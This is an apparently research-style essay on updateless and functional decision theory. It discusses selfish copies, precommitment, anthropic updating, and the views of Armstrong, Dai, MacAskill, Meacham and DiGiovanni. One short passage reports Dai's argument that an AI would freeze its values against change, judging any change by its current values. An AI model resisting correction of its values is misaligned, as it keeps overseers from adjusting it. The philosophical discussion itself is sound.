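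At 68p, the linking defeats itself. Suppose both copies believe that they will decide alike. One who is indifferent to the colour values a joint purchase at −2p and refuses. For one who likes it, the extra 5p raises the value to 3p, so she buys. If their tastes differ, they act differently, and what they believed is false. If they drop the belief, each considers her own purchase alone, finds it a bad deal, and refuses. They then do act alike, but only because they haven't assumed that they will. (If a copy enjoys only her own coupon, she should stop buying at 70p, so the band where the linking fails is slightly narrower than Armstrong's.)

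More than one linking can be self-confirming. Armstrong notes that CDT itself can be seen as adopting one, in which the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent. Two agents who believe this at 60p both refuse the coupon, and nothing shows them that they were wrong. Something must therefore lead both agents to the more profitable linking. Armstrong compares this to a magical brand that forces all who bear it to cooperate with each other. A common ancestor would want all its descendants to take the brand. No such brand exists, but he says that people who can precommit can reach the same cooperation. He presents the resulting theory as a way to secure certain gains rather than an account of what rationality requires.

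His linkings also hold with certainty, whereas most real resemblances between agents don't. Suppose that buying the coupon makes a copy think the other is more likely to buy, by an amount r. Leaving tastes aside, the purchase breaks even at

x = (1 + r)/(2 + r)

This gives £1/2 when the choices are unconnected, 60p when r is 1/2, and £2/3 when r is 1. The formula is easy to use once r is known, but no accepted method exists for calculating r from a description of two similar minds. Armstrong's paper excludes cases where the choices are probably but not certainly linked.

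Diverged copies also need a way to divide what they gain by cooperating, and Armstrong assumes that they have one. Identical copies with shared aims don't need it, since the pair gets $20 whichever of them chooses A. But if option A comes with a picture that only its owner will enjoy, each copy has a reason to prefer the mapping that gives her A, and copy 2 may object to putting the mappings in alphabetical order.

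## Copies who know which they are and want things for themselves

Two copies have something small to disagree about when only one of them will enjoy a picture. They disagree completely if each wants only her own good and already knows which copy she is. In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gives a simple example. An experimenter is about to copy you. Afterwards he will let one copy, the chooser, decide between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy.

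Suppose you care only about your own pleasure and think you have an even chance of becoming either copy. If the chooser keeps 1 unit of pleasure for herself, your expected gain is 1/2. If she gives the other copy 2 units, your expected gain is 1, so you hope she will give. But once the chooser knows her role, keeping gets her 1 unit and giving gets her nothing, so she keeps. More generally, if q is your probability of becoming the chooser, keeping is worth q and giving is worth 2(1 − q), so you want her to give whenever q is below 2/3.

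In the counterfactual mugging, the agent learns how a coin landed and stops caring about the world where it landed the other way. The chooser doesn't learn which possible world is actual, because there is only one, containing both copies, and she always knew that one copy would choose and the other wouldn't. Whether her aims have changed depends on how we state them. She still wants "pleasure for me", as she did before the copying, but "me" now means one of two people, and her ranking of the two outcomes has reversed.

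Precommitment would solve your problem. Before the copying, you would give up as much as half a unit for a machine that automatically delivers the 2 units to the other copy. If UDT makes precommitment unnecessary, it should get you the same result without the machine.

### Shared aims, or an answer in the dark

The conflict disappears if both copies want to maximize the pair's total pleasure. Giving is then worth 2 and keeping is worth 1, both before and after the copying, so the chooser gives without any bond.

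It can also disappear if selfish copies have to answer before they learn their roles. The experimenter asks both of them and later uses only the chooser's answer. If they are certain to answer alike, "give" is worth 1 unit to each of them on average and "keep" is worth 1/2. But a CDT copy still says "keep", because she takes the other's answer as fixed. Her own answer matters only if she turns out to be the chooser, when "keep" gets her 1 unit and "give" gets her nothing. If the answers match with probability m, "give" is worth m and "keep" is worth 1.5 − m, so a copy who takes the correlation into account says "give" only if m exceeds 3/4.

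Once the chooser knows her role, correlation no longer helps. The other copy has no decision to make, so the chooser's act can't be evidence of a generous act by the other copy. An EDT chooser therefore keeps the pleasure. A TDT chooser does too, because she doesn't want anything for the other copy, even though the output of her computation determines what it receives.

Learning one's role can also change the price of a bet. In the incubator, suppose that heads produces one person, in room 1, and tails produces two, in rooms 1 and 2. While the lights are off, a psychologically selfish person considers a plan to pay £x for a ticket if she learns that she is in room 1. The ticket pays £1 on heads. On tails she has only an even chance of being the one who pays, so the plan is worth

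1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x/2 = 1/2 − 3x/4

and she should be willing to pay up to £2/3. When she learns that she is in room 1, she knows that she is the one who would pay on tails. The ticket is then worth 1/2 − x to her, and her limit falls to £1/2. At 60p, the plan was worth 5p in the dark, and carrying it out is worth −10p in the light. Armstrong, discussing this example with Dai, explains that the news changes her utility as well as her information. (A physically selfish person has a limit of £1/2 both before and after, because she gives no weight to the heads world in which someone else occupies room 1.)

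### What a utility function over whole worlds leaves out

In Dai's example, UDT compares only two world-histories. In the first, the chooser has 1 unit and the other copy has none. In the second, the chooser has none and the other copy has 2. Elga's centred worlds would each mark one of the copies as "me", but UDT's utility function applies to histories that mark neither.

UDT can use a weight for each copy. If the chooser's pleasure has weight w and the other copy's has weight 1 − w, keeping is worth w and giving is worth 2(1 − w). The agent gives if w is below 2/3 and keeps if it is above. An agent using UDT will act consistently on either ranking, but UDT doesn't specify which ranking to adopt. Dai once wrote that UDT essentially forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies. He later wrote, more carefully, that the utility function may value some copies more than others but must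 stay the same whatever the agent observes.

The limits for w and q are the same, but an even chance of being either copy does not imply equal weights. This chance can't refer to any random event in the history, because the experimenter tosses no coin and both copies certainly exist. An egoist who goes from "I might be either" to "both count equally" has made a decision about her values, and the chooser can decline to make it.

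### Three designs for a selfish agent

In the post itself, Dai asks how one could build selfishness into an agent at all, and describes three possible designs.

An agent could value its own perceptions. Dai's model is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives as input. This looks like ordinary human selfishness, and one commenter saw no mystery in it, since you are connected only to your own nervous system and feel only your own pains. Such an agent refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Another commenter, who doubted that the mugging has a right answer, asked whether this was the only objection. Dai invented the pleasure example in reply. Before the copying, this egoist wants the chooser to give, and the egoist who becomes the chooser wants to keep, so it would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent first. (AIXI itself is a poor test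 case. Commenters pointed out that it considers only computable worlds and isn't computable, so it can't recognise itself in any of them, let alone a copy.)

Alternatively, a UDT agent could be created with a utility function that contains a detailed description of the one individual who matters. This agent never changes its mind, but its choice in the pleasure example depends on whom the description fits. If it fits both copies, the chooser gives. If it specifies the original body, a chooser with that body keeps, and her earlier self would have approved. A chooser with the new body gives the 2 units away, because her utility function describes somebody else. She then acts more like a loyal employee than an egoist. One commenter asked a similar question about an agent that its owner carries in a backpack.

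Dai's own objection to this design is that nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. A commenter replied that a brain can point to a person without describing him. Suppose a computer stores a number that marks a position in one of its files. If you transfer only the number to another computer, it refers to different data, but if you move the whole machine, it still refers to the same data. In the same way, a brain can pick out one person as "the person whose brain this is". This is a plausible account of how people manage to be selfish, but it fails when a person is copied. If you copy the whole machine, each number refers to the file on its own machine, and likewise two copies of a person would each point to themselves and again want different things.

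In the remaining design, the agent starts by caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Your two copies make the same observations until one learns that she is the chooser. Until then, the agent counts the pleasure of both copies and prefers giving to keeping, by 2 to 1. The chooser then stops caring about the other copy and prefers keeping, by 1 to 0.

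| What the agent values | Before the copying | The chooser, knowing her role |
|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | give | keep |
| Whoever fits a fixed description | depends on the description | same as before |
| Everyone who shares its observations | give | keep |

Dai argues that an AI with narrowing values would freeze them, because it judges any change to its values by its current ones. The result depends on when it freezes them. If it does so just before the copying, each copy cares about both, and the chooser gives the pleasure away. If it thinks of freezing them only after it has become the chooser, it permanently cares only about itself and keeps the pleasure.

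A human might instead go back to earlier values, because humans judge themselves by something Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy" and doesn't claim to understand. A chooser who goes back to the values she had before she learned her role will give, but she has no obvious reason to stop there and remain selfish.

One commenter proposed treating selfishness as a goal the agent doesn't fully know yet. Before the copying, the goal might be the welfare of either copy, and the agent will learn which by observation. The agent then doesn't want to fix its values early, because that would commit it to a guess. This would make sense if one agent were learning one fact, but in the pleasure example two agents learn different goals, and only the chooser can act on hers. Before the copying, the agent expects 1/2 if the chooser acts on what she learns and 1 if she gives regardless, so an egoist who is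 uncertain in this way still has a reason to bind her.

### Opening one's eyes on a bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which you would take. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she tells you that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your behaviour again.

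FDT recommends taking Left. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left costs D/10²⁴ on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100, so Left is the better policy unless D exceeds 10²⁶. MacAskill finds it absurd for someone who can see the bomb to take Left. Under his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring must choose the act with the highest utility. Here that is taking Right, which both CDT and EDT recommend.

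In the discussion of the critique, Dai asked what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take it, so anyone who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor has made a very rare mistake. UDT then also recommends taking Right. But if the simulated person sees a bomb too, someone who sees one can't tell whether she is simulated or real. If she is selfish in the indexical sense, she can reason that a simulation ends as soon as it chooses, so her choice can only matter to her if she is real, in which case Left will burn her. She therefore takes Right. UDT can't reproduce this reasoning, because it evaluates whole histories, in which the simulated person's choice determines whether the real person faces a bomb.

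Another participant replied that this selfish person, before opening her eyes, would have wanted to bind herself to Left. At that point a policy of Left costs her practically nothing, while a policy of Right costs her $100 if she is real. On this view, the intuition in favour of Right only reflects her failure to commit in time. Dai conceded that she would have wanted the commitment, but she could answer that nobody made it and that, given her values, it is now rational to take Right. He didn't know how to reply to her without showing that such values are somehow wrong. The other participant agreed that Right would be rational for her in that situation.

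Some defenders of FDT avoid the difficulty by saying they don't hold the values that cause it. In *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one of them answers the objection that a person who thinks of herself as an algorithm should stop caring about the person in the real world. The defender says that FDT, like every other decision rule, becomes "kind of incoherent" when combined with indexical selfishness, but that this is no problem for someone who isn't selfish in that way. The claim about other rules seems too strong. Under CDT, the chooser should keep the pleasure and her earlier self should stop her, so the advice conflicts over time but is definite at each time. People who do want things for themselves also still need a decision theory. Dai thinks that many people want things for themselves, and that designers could more easily avoid the problem in an AI by not giving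 it such values.

One participant in a later debate suggested that FDT is just CDT for people who value all their copies equally, and concluded that the dispute is mostly about words. Dai accepted that a difference in values explains much of why people find UDT counterintuitive, but he did not accept that the dispute is verbal, because an agent with indexical values and CDT would rewrite both if it could. Another participant objected that the twins in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate under FDT even though neither cares about the other. That is true, but each twin who cooperates receives $1,000,000 that she wants for herself, while the chooser who gives receives nothing she wants.

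### Completing the definition of "me"

Physical and psychological selfishness are only two of the ways to extend ordinary selfishness to people who have been copied. Armstrong thinks the question of which extension is correct is badly posed. Each complete extension is a utility function that UDT can use, and every theory of personal identity supplies one, because an agent can care about whoever that theory counts as itself.

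Here is how several of them apply to the pleasure example.

| Who will be "me" after the copying | Value of keeping | Value of giving |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 1 | 2 |
| One copy, with an even chance of each | 1/2 | 1 |
| The one with the original body, who is the chooser | 1 | 0 |
| The one with the original body, who isn't the chooser | 0 | 2 |
| Neither, since nobody can survive as two people | 0 | 0 |

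Armstrong calls the view in the last row mildly ridiculous, but it still specifies definite preferences. UDT can use the even chance in the second row to rank histories only if that chance becomes a weight of 1/2 for each copy and stays at 1/2 after the chooser learns which copy she is.

The group that a selfish agent averages over must also stay the same as evidence comes in. Dai tested a definition that lets the group shrink, using a thought experiment about a hundred ordinary people. An experimenter tosses a fair coin, tells ninety-nine of them how it landed, and tells the remaining one the opposite. If you hear "heads", a ticket that pays $1 on heads should be worth up to 99 cents to you. But suppose you average only over the people who might be you, given what you have heard. If the ticket costs x dollars, the average is a gain of 1 − x on heads, when ninety-nine people heard "heads",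 and a loss of x on tails, when only one did. Heads and tails count equally, so you would pay at most 50 cents. Armstrong replied that the average should cover all hundred people, which fixes the group before anybody hears anything and restores the limit of 99 cents.

Any complete definition removes the conflict if the agent adopts it before being copied and both copies keep it. The chooser can object that she has as much right to complete the definition as her earlier self had, and that she completes it as "this person here". Calling the question badly posed doesn't answer her objection, because it implies that her definition is no worse than the others.

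Armstrong explains why an earlier self would want to settle her copies' choices in advance. A CDT agent who cares about all her own future selves, but not about anyone else's, wants her duplicates to cooperate and value one another. If they inherit her values unchanged, they will be rivals, so she wants them to be selfish in a different way from her. Armstrong lists three remedies: UDT, CDT with precommitments, and a form of selfishness that values all copies equally. But an agent who starts with indexical values has to give them up to use UDT. If she does this before the copying to control what the chooser will do, she is precommitting, because her act fixes a later choice. This requires an earlier self who foresees the copying and can change what she values.

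### Naming the favoured person

The participant who debated the bomb with Dai also suggested that an agent who failed to commit herself before seeing the bomb could adopt UDT from then on, with a utility function that counts only copies in that position. She would then take Right, and her utility function would apply to whole histories, as UDT requires. In the pleasure example, the chooser would adopt a function that counts only the chooser's pleasure, and she would keep it.

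Dai found nothing formally wrong with this repair, but said that the chooser would no longer be selfish in the indexical sense. She would be selfish in some other, perhaps alien, way, and might reasonably want to think about it for a long time first. For example, if someone copied the chooser again, both new copies would inherit a concern for "the chooser", and one of them might have to decide whether that still meant her. Dai also doubted that people could make such a change binding without technology for modifying themselves. The repair also gives up what you wanted before the copying. It treats the chooser's later preference as a legitimate utility function, and you lose the 1/2 that a bond would have gained you.

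Another suggestion is to name the original as the beneficiary, so that a copy who doesn't know whether she is the original serves the original's interests. That fails if the copying process destroys the original and builds two successors, or if there never was an original. Its proposer replied that the copies could then defer to whatever the original would have defined as its successor. But this again depends on someone who existed before the copies did.

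### Bargaining between the copies

Two selfish copies might cooperate by making a deal, as selfish people often do. Under one proposal, a sufficiently intelligent agent would make the deal at start-up, before it had observed anything, by rewriting itself to maximise a weighted sum of the selfish utilities of all its future copies. Each copy's weight would be the agent's prior probability of being that copy. In your case each copy gets a weight of 1/2, so the chooser gives. Critics pointed out that an agent might not know about its copies, might need to observe the world before it could alter itself, or might have a mind as hard to rewrite as a human brain. The proposer replied that he had idealised UDT agents in mind rather than people.

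If the copies bargain after learning their roles, the chooser is in a much stronger position, because without an agreement she can take 1 unit while the other copy gets nothing. If the other copy could share what she receives, giving the chooser between 1 and 2 units would leave them both better off, and splitting the gain evenly would leave the chooser with 1.5 and the other copy with 0.5. But the other copy would share only after receiving the gift, so she is in the position of Parfit's traveller once he has reached town. Timeless reasoning helps here, as it helped him, because a chooser who knows that the other copy reasons as TDT does can expect her to share.

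As Dai describes the example, though, the copies can't transfer pleasure to each other. The other copy has nothing to offer, so the chooser has no selfish reason to deal with her. That would change if the experiment were repeated with the roles reversed, since each could then reward the other's generosity.

There is also no settled theory of what two updateless agents with different aims should do. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* says that UDT really makes sense only for a single agent, and that nobody has successfully extended it to games with several. A UDT agent has the advantage over agents that update, and can bully them in a game like Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. But two selfish copies can't both be the bully. In earlier cases, the copies counted as one agent in two places because they ranked histories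 alike. These copies run the same code but rank the two histories in opposite orders, so for this purpose they are two agents.

### Copies who never had a common past

Most of these repairs rely on the view of an earlier person who didn't yet know which copy she would be. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes this explicit by treating verdicts such as taking Left as "cooperating with your past self", a consideration from outside decision theory. In the pleasure example, the past self is real. Both copies remember her, and the chooser knows that her past self hoped for a gift, though she may decide that this is no reason to give.

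Now suppose the incubator creates the two copies from nothing, in dark rooms, and after a minute lights up a sign that tells one of them she is the chooser. They have no past self, but for that minute neither knows her role. One participant in a debate with Dai imagined an agent that has just started running, with its utility function in a sealed envelope, and suggested that before opening the envelope it should promise to cooperate with every agent in the same position. The copies could use their minute in the same way. If their decisions are linked, each expects 1 unit from a joint promise to give and 1/2 from a joint decision to keep. So they don't need a common past self, but they still need a way to make the promise binding, because the chooser will have a selfish reason to break it once the sign lights up.

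Finally, suppose the machine paints the signs before it creates anyone, and each person's first experience is reading hers. The chooser has never been uncertain about her role. She has no earlier values to restore, and no one like her ever had an even chance of becoming either copy. Someone with such a chance would have preferred giving, by 1 to 1/2, but that person is imaginary. A stranger who cared equally about both copies would also prefer giving, by 2 to 1, but the chooser doesn't share the stranger's concern. If she gives, she must either care about the other copy after all or believe she is bound by a decision that nobody was ever in a position to make.

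## Is a copy bound by a choice nobody made?

The chooser whose first experience was reading her sign has never agreed to anything. UDT doesn't ask whether she has, but people often defend it with an argument about commitment that seems to apply to her:

1. If you had been able to commit yourself in advance, you would have wanted to commit to the best policy.
2. Not having had the opportunity makes no difference to what you should do now.
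3. So you should act as if you had committed yourself.

The argument about Sleeping Beauty starts from wishes she really had on Sunday and can remember, but someone the incubator has just made has no earlier wishes, so the argument must start from imaginary ones. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defended updating in the 2024 forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, raises this objection in his replies to readers. He accepts that his choice might look mistaken to a hypothetical predecessor who had to pick a plan before knowing who she would be, but says he doesn't share that perspective.

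A defender of UDT can answer that the predecessor is only a way of describing a calculation, and that a policy has the same value whether or not anyone existed to calculate it. This is a good answer when the copies share their aims, because an imaginary predecessor with the same aims differs from them only in knowing less. It doesn't help with the selfish chooser, because we would have to invent her predecessor's aims too, and we could choose aims that favour either giving or keeping.

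The claim that a missed opportunity makes no difference is too strong. Suppose a homeowner would have paid $500 for a year's fire insurance, but nobody offered it and the year passed without a fire. She doesn't now owe anybody $500. UDT also implies that she shouldn't pay, because no insurer would have paid her if the house had burned down, so paying gains her nothing in any world. Omega, by contrast, rewards anyone who would have paid, whether because of a contract or her own reasoning. Likewise, if one person in the incubator buys Armstrong's coupon, so does the other, with or without a contract. The argument needs only the narrower claim that a missed opportunity makes no difference when the same acts would have the same results without the bond.

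Some participants in forum debates doubt that this condition holds as often as UDT's supporters assume. The decision to bind may be evidence about different agents than the later act is. For example, someone who programs a machine today probably decides much as other people do today, while the machine may decide a thousand years from now much as other advanced machines do. The programmer might not want the machine to act on correlations that her own decision doesn't share. Two new copies of one person are unlikely to have this problem, but their distant descendants might.

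Even if we accept both claims, the conclusion leaves open when you are supposed to have committed yourself. You will pay if you imagine committing just before Omega tosses the coin, but not if you imagine committing just after it lands tails. So we also need to know how much the imagined earlier self knew.

### Committing when you can and updating when you can't

DiGiovanni combines EDT with SIA, or with SSA and a large reference class. He treats making a commitment as another action that an agent may or may not be able to take. EDT recommends the best action available, and a binding commitment makes some later actions unavailable.

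He applies this to Briggs's bets, on which a Beauty who follows EDT and SIA loses nearly $5 however the coin lands. If she can commit on Sunday, she foresees the loss and commits to taking only Sunday's bet. Otherwise, she wakes up, gives tails a probability of 2/3, and takes the second bet as well. DiGiovanni sees no mistake in this, because she makes the second choice after waking, and by the standards she has then the second bet is good, even though the two bets together are bad by the standards she had on Sunday.

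This is a fair reply to the charge that any bookmaker can exploit her, but only if she can bind herself. On Sunday, taking only the first bet is worth 1.5ε to her and taking all of them is worth −$5 + 3ε, so she would pay up to $5 − 1.5ε for a device that made her refuse the later ones. A UDT agent wouldn't pay for the device, because it would refuse the later bets anyway.

DiGiovanni argues that Beauty's 2/3 confidence in tails is still useful even if she would bind herself to ignore it, because she uses it whenever she has a decision to make, and someone who has truly bound herself has no decision left. He also thinks we have reasons for our beliefs apart from how well we bet. If your whole life consisted of a single decision, with no series of bets for anyone to exploit, you would presumably still think some beliefs more reasonable than others. And if Beauty should update only when she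 isn't an EDT agent, someone unsure about EDT would have to adjust her confidence in tails according to her confidence in EDT, which he finds a bizarre way to form beliefs about a coin.

DiGiovanni's own case for updating starts from what "I" refers to. If it refers to a first-person perspective that was equally likely to belong to any observer in a given world, then my evidence is more likely in worlds where a larger share of observers have it, which gives SSA with a large reference class. If I was also more likely to exist in worlds with more observers, the result is SIA. A critic objected that DiGiovanni had simply assumed the perspective could have belonged to anyone. DiGiovanni does acknowledge the alternative, that "I" could only ever have been the person I am, and says it has some merit.

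He also argues that agents who refuse to update on their own position can do badly by their critics' standards. In his example, ten people with identical thoughts close their eyes, and God tosses a fair coin. God puts a red jacket on one of them at random if the coin lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Each person in a red jacket may then accept a deal. We can suppose it gains her $5 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person.

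Under SSA with the minimal reference class, an agent who sees her jacket still gives heads 1/2, because somebody was bound to get one. If she counts only her own money, she values the deal at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = +$2 and accepts. She would also accept if she cared about everyone but thought the others' choices had nothing to do with hers. With SIA, she would give tails 10/11, value the deal at about −$0.45, and refuse. So the minimal class leads to the best policy only when the agent cares about everyone who shares her evidence and treats their choices as linked to hers. This counts against combining EDT with the minimal class, but not against UDT, which compares the policies directly and refuses the deal.

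### The updateless answer

In reply to DiGiovanni, Dai pointed out that an agent who expects its later self to act against its present wishes has a reason to make itself updateless. It can leave the detailed planning to its later self, which may be better placed to do it. Over time, most agents might therefore be updateless or descend from agents that made this change. Dai found it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody would end up doing it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents wouldn't update because their predecessors had bound them. Nobody had bound him, he said, so it was no surprise that something else was best for him.

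Dai then imagined someone who isn't yet sure about updatelessness. She resolves that if she ever decides in its favour, she will use the prior she has today. If she does, she may reflect that she would have made the same resolution at fifteen had she known about updatelessness. Her failure to make it at that age would look like a historical accident, and nothing seems to stop her from correcting it by acting on the prior she had then. DiGiovanni sees nothing to correct, because from his current perspective he has made no mistake.

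By this point the two sides agree about what each policy would earn. DiGiovanni describes the principle he rejects as the view that decisions simply ought to be optimal by some prior. He sees no reason to act from an earlier perspective once he has left it, since the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He admits that he can't call someone wrong for holding the principle as a basic belief, but says the sure-loss argument was supposed to persuade people who don't already hold it. His objection seems right, because a loss calculated with Sunday's probabilities matters on Monday only to someone who thinks those probabilities still count.

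But his remark about worlds that don't exist fits Omega better than it fits Beauty. Once Omega announces tails, you know that the heads world isn't real, whereas Beauty wakes without knowing which world is real and so can't dismiss heads as imaginary. Someone who keeps her probability for heads at 1/2 on waking can refuse Briggs's second bet and also refuse to pay Omega, because she does update when Omega tells her how the coin landed. So for copies who don't yet know which world is real, part of the dispute is about whether waking is evidence at all. The basic disagreement about worlds one has ruled out comes later, when the lights go on and the copies learn which world they are in.

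### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Some people who sympathise with UDT avoid this disagreement by saying that it isn't a theory of rational choice. On their reading, you make one general commitment, to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Suppose Omega knows an embarrassing secret and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Making threats takes Omega a little effort, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. If you have already resolved never to give in, it probably won't threaten you. The general commitment covers this threat and others that you haven't thought of. If it later requires you to do something that leaves you worse off, you needn't think that the act is rational in itself, only that you are cooperating with your past self.

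An agent has to make a commitment at some particular time, and it may then have reason to commit to less than UDT requires. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born. A CDT agent who can bind herself will still take both boxes, because nothing she does can affect the prediction. CDT gives her no reason to commit to whatever would have been best before her birth.

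The timing of the commitment matters even more for copies. The chooser who has known her role from her first moment can still make the general commitment, but by then she has no selfish reason to include giving the pleasure away in it.

Philosophers discussed similar questions before UDT. Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* is the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan one has made even when another act now looks better. David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, whose proposals differ in detail, also give weight to plans or commitments the agent actually made. On these views, Beauty can have a reason on Monday to do what she planned on Sunday, but a person made from nothing has no such reason because she has never planned anything.

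Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the opposite approach in 2004. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one after another over two minutes. Each piece she eats gives her utility equal to its size, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses 10 for being expelled from Eden. Taking any one piece doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many, so she is always better off taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when stopping after a hundred pieces would have given her almost 1. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve chose rationally at each step, though the ability to bind herself would have been useful.

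Meacham calls the idea behind this the *Binding Principle*: a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He shows how much the principle would excuse with an example from Arntzenius, in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you are going to win it. A winning bet pays more on the Red Sox and a losing bet costs less, so an EDT agent always bets on them and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. The EDT agent would have bound herself beforehand to bet on the Yankees if she could, so by the Binding Principle her losses are no objection to EDT.

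Meacham rejects the principle, arguing that if Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, this shows only that she would have been fine in a different situation. She would also do better if she were omniscient, but nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't. The excuse would be reasonable if every theory led unbound agents to disaster, but he describes one that doesn't.

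A critic of the argument from commitment could borrow Meacham's point. If a problem in which you can bind yourself is a different problem, then what you would do there doesn't settle what you should do here. Meacham doesn't need to infer one from the other, because he defends his theory by its verdicts on cases, which he thinks compare well with those of standard decision theory. This defense won't persuade anyone who finds it absurd to pay Omega.

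### Meacham's alternative

Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. A strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, where a problem consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. The value of a strategy is

Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. The function iu gives the agent's initial utilities, and ic(w : s) is the probability of w if she follows strategy s, calculated from her initial credences by either the causal or the evidential method. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. This rule is very close to UDT, but it doesn't include the idea of one computation running in several places. The agent needs no willpower, and it doesn't matter whether she ever made a plan.

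Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities and her best estimate of her initial credences. If the selfish chooser remembers being copied, the two versions give different results, because her initial utilities favour giving and her current ones favour keeping. If she has no past, her initial utilities are her current ones, so she keeps the pleasure on both versions.

DiGiovanni cites Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of *time-slice rationality* as a precedent for his own view. Hedden holds that what it is rational for someone to do depends on her state of mind at the time, and that her earlier attitudes have no special authority over her. Beauty's resolution on Sunday therefore doesn't bind her on Monday unless it has physically restricted her options. Both Hedden's view and Armstrong's principle about irrelevant outside details imply that a person with a past and a person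 without one should choose alike if nothing else differs. But Armstrong uses his principle to extend Beauty's hypothetical commitment to people who never had a Sunday, while on Hedden's view Beauty herself would not be bound by it.

| View | What constrains a later choice | Someone with no past |
|---|---|---|
| General commitment | a commitment she has made | unconstrained until she makes one |
| McClennen, Gauthier, Bratman | a plan or commitment of her own | unconstrained until she forms one |
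| Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne | a binding act she has performed | unconstrained, even if she ends up worse off |
| Meacham | the best strategy by her initial credences | constrained, if she has suitable initial credences |
| Hedden | nothing beyond her present state and options | unconstrained, as she would be with a past |

Meacham also suggests extending his theory to coordinate different people's actions as well as one person's actions at different times. This would suit copies who have never been one person. He builds the extension on something like objective Bayesianism, the view that everyone ought to start from the same probabilities.

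### Whose prior, and from when?

Meacham considers three interpretations of "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to prefer her first credences to, say, her last. He is more attracted to her *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. The third, related option is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

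The choice affects what people in the incubator should pay for the coupon if they share a single cause. Suppose two of them believe in SIA from their first thought, so they have never given tails less than 2/3. If they treat that as their prior and then count both purchases on tails, they will pay up to £4/5. That repeats the gnome's double counting, even though they never updated after their first thought. To arrive at £2/3, they need to use the coin's even chance, though none of them has ever held that credence about their own situation. So someone with no past can't get the best policy just by using her first beliefs as her prior.

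An agent who decides to become updateless today faces a similar problem. DiGiovanni recommends that she use the prior she has when she changes, which includes every update she has made by then. In Yudkowsky's green-room problem, a copy refuses the group's bet if she becomes updateless before opening her eyes, but accepts it if she does so after seeing the green walls.

Going further back avoids this but discards more knowledge. One participant in the debate with Dai asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to lock in their decisions. The 2025 post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes a more extreme version, in which an agent keeps every commitment it would have made before it existed, because others may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would have known only what pure reason could tell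 it about the universe, so any mistakes in its prior would have enormous effects.

The post also considers starting shortly after the agent's creation, when the agent knows some basic facts. It could simply precommit then, but according to the post, a new agent has no time to think through every commitment it might need. UDT lets it work them out later, when it has recognised that they would have been worth making.

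### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

If Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, only one outcome was ever possible. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto says that someone who expects to play this game has a reason not to learn the digit. Once she knows it, she cares only about the world where the digit has that value, so she loses the benefits of cooperating with the person she would have been if the digit had been different. But mathematical knowledge is useful for many other purposes. The same trade-off arises for the trillionth digit of π, the tenth digit, and Fermat's last theorem, and most people already know some of these facts.

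Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. His own green-room problem, where the coin was a digit of π, illustrates this. Suppose the copies have time to calculate the digit. A policy of calculating it and accepting the bet only if the digit means heads is worth 0.5 × $12 = $6, compared with $0 for always refusing. So under UDT they should calculate the digit and act on the result. If Omega asks for $100 on the basis of the same digit, UDT requires them to pay even after they have calculated it.

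Soto discusses a similar suggestion, that an agent should learn everything and then decide which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, it loses the benefits of not updating, and if it doesn't, the agent is just updateless. Yudkowsky's agent takes the second option, so it must keep giving weight to a value of the digit that it can prove is wrong. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once mistaken about mathematics.

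Demski (2024) illustrates the cost in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* with an Omega that returns every week to ask for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. A UDT agent with an even prior keeps paying forever, because the same reasoning applies each week. Demski expects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed, especially if a digit of π had been used in place of a coin.

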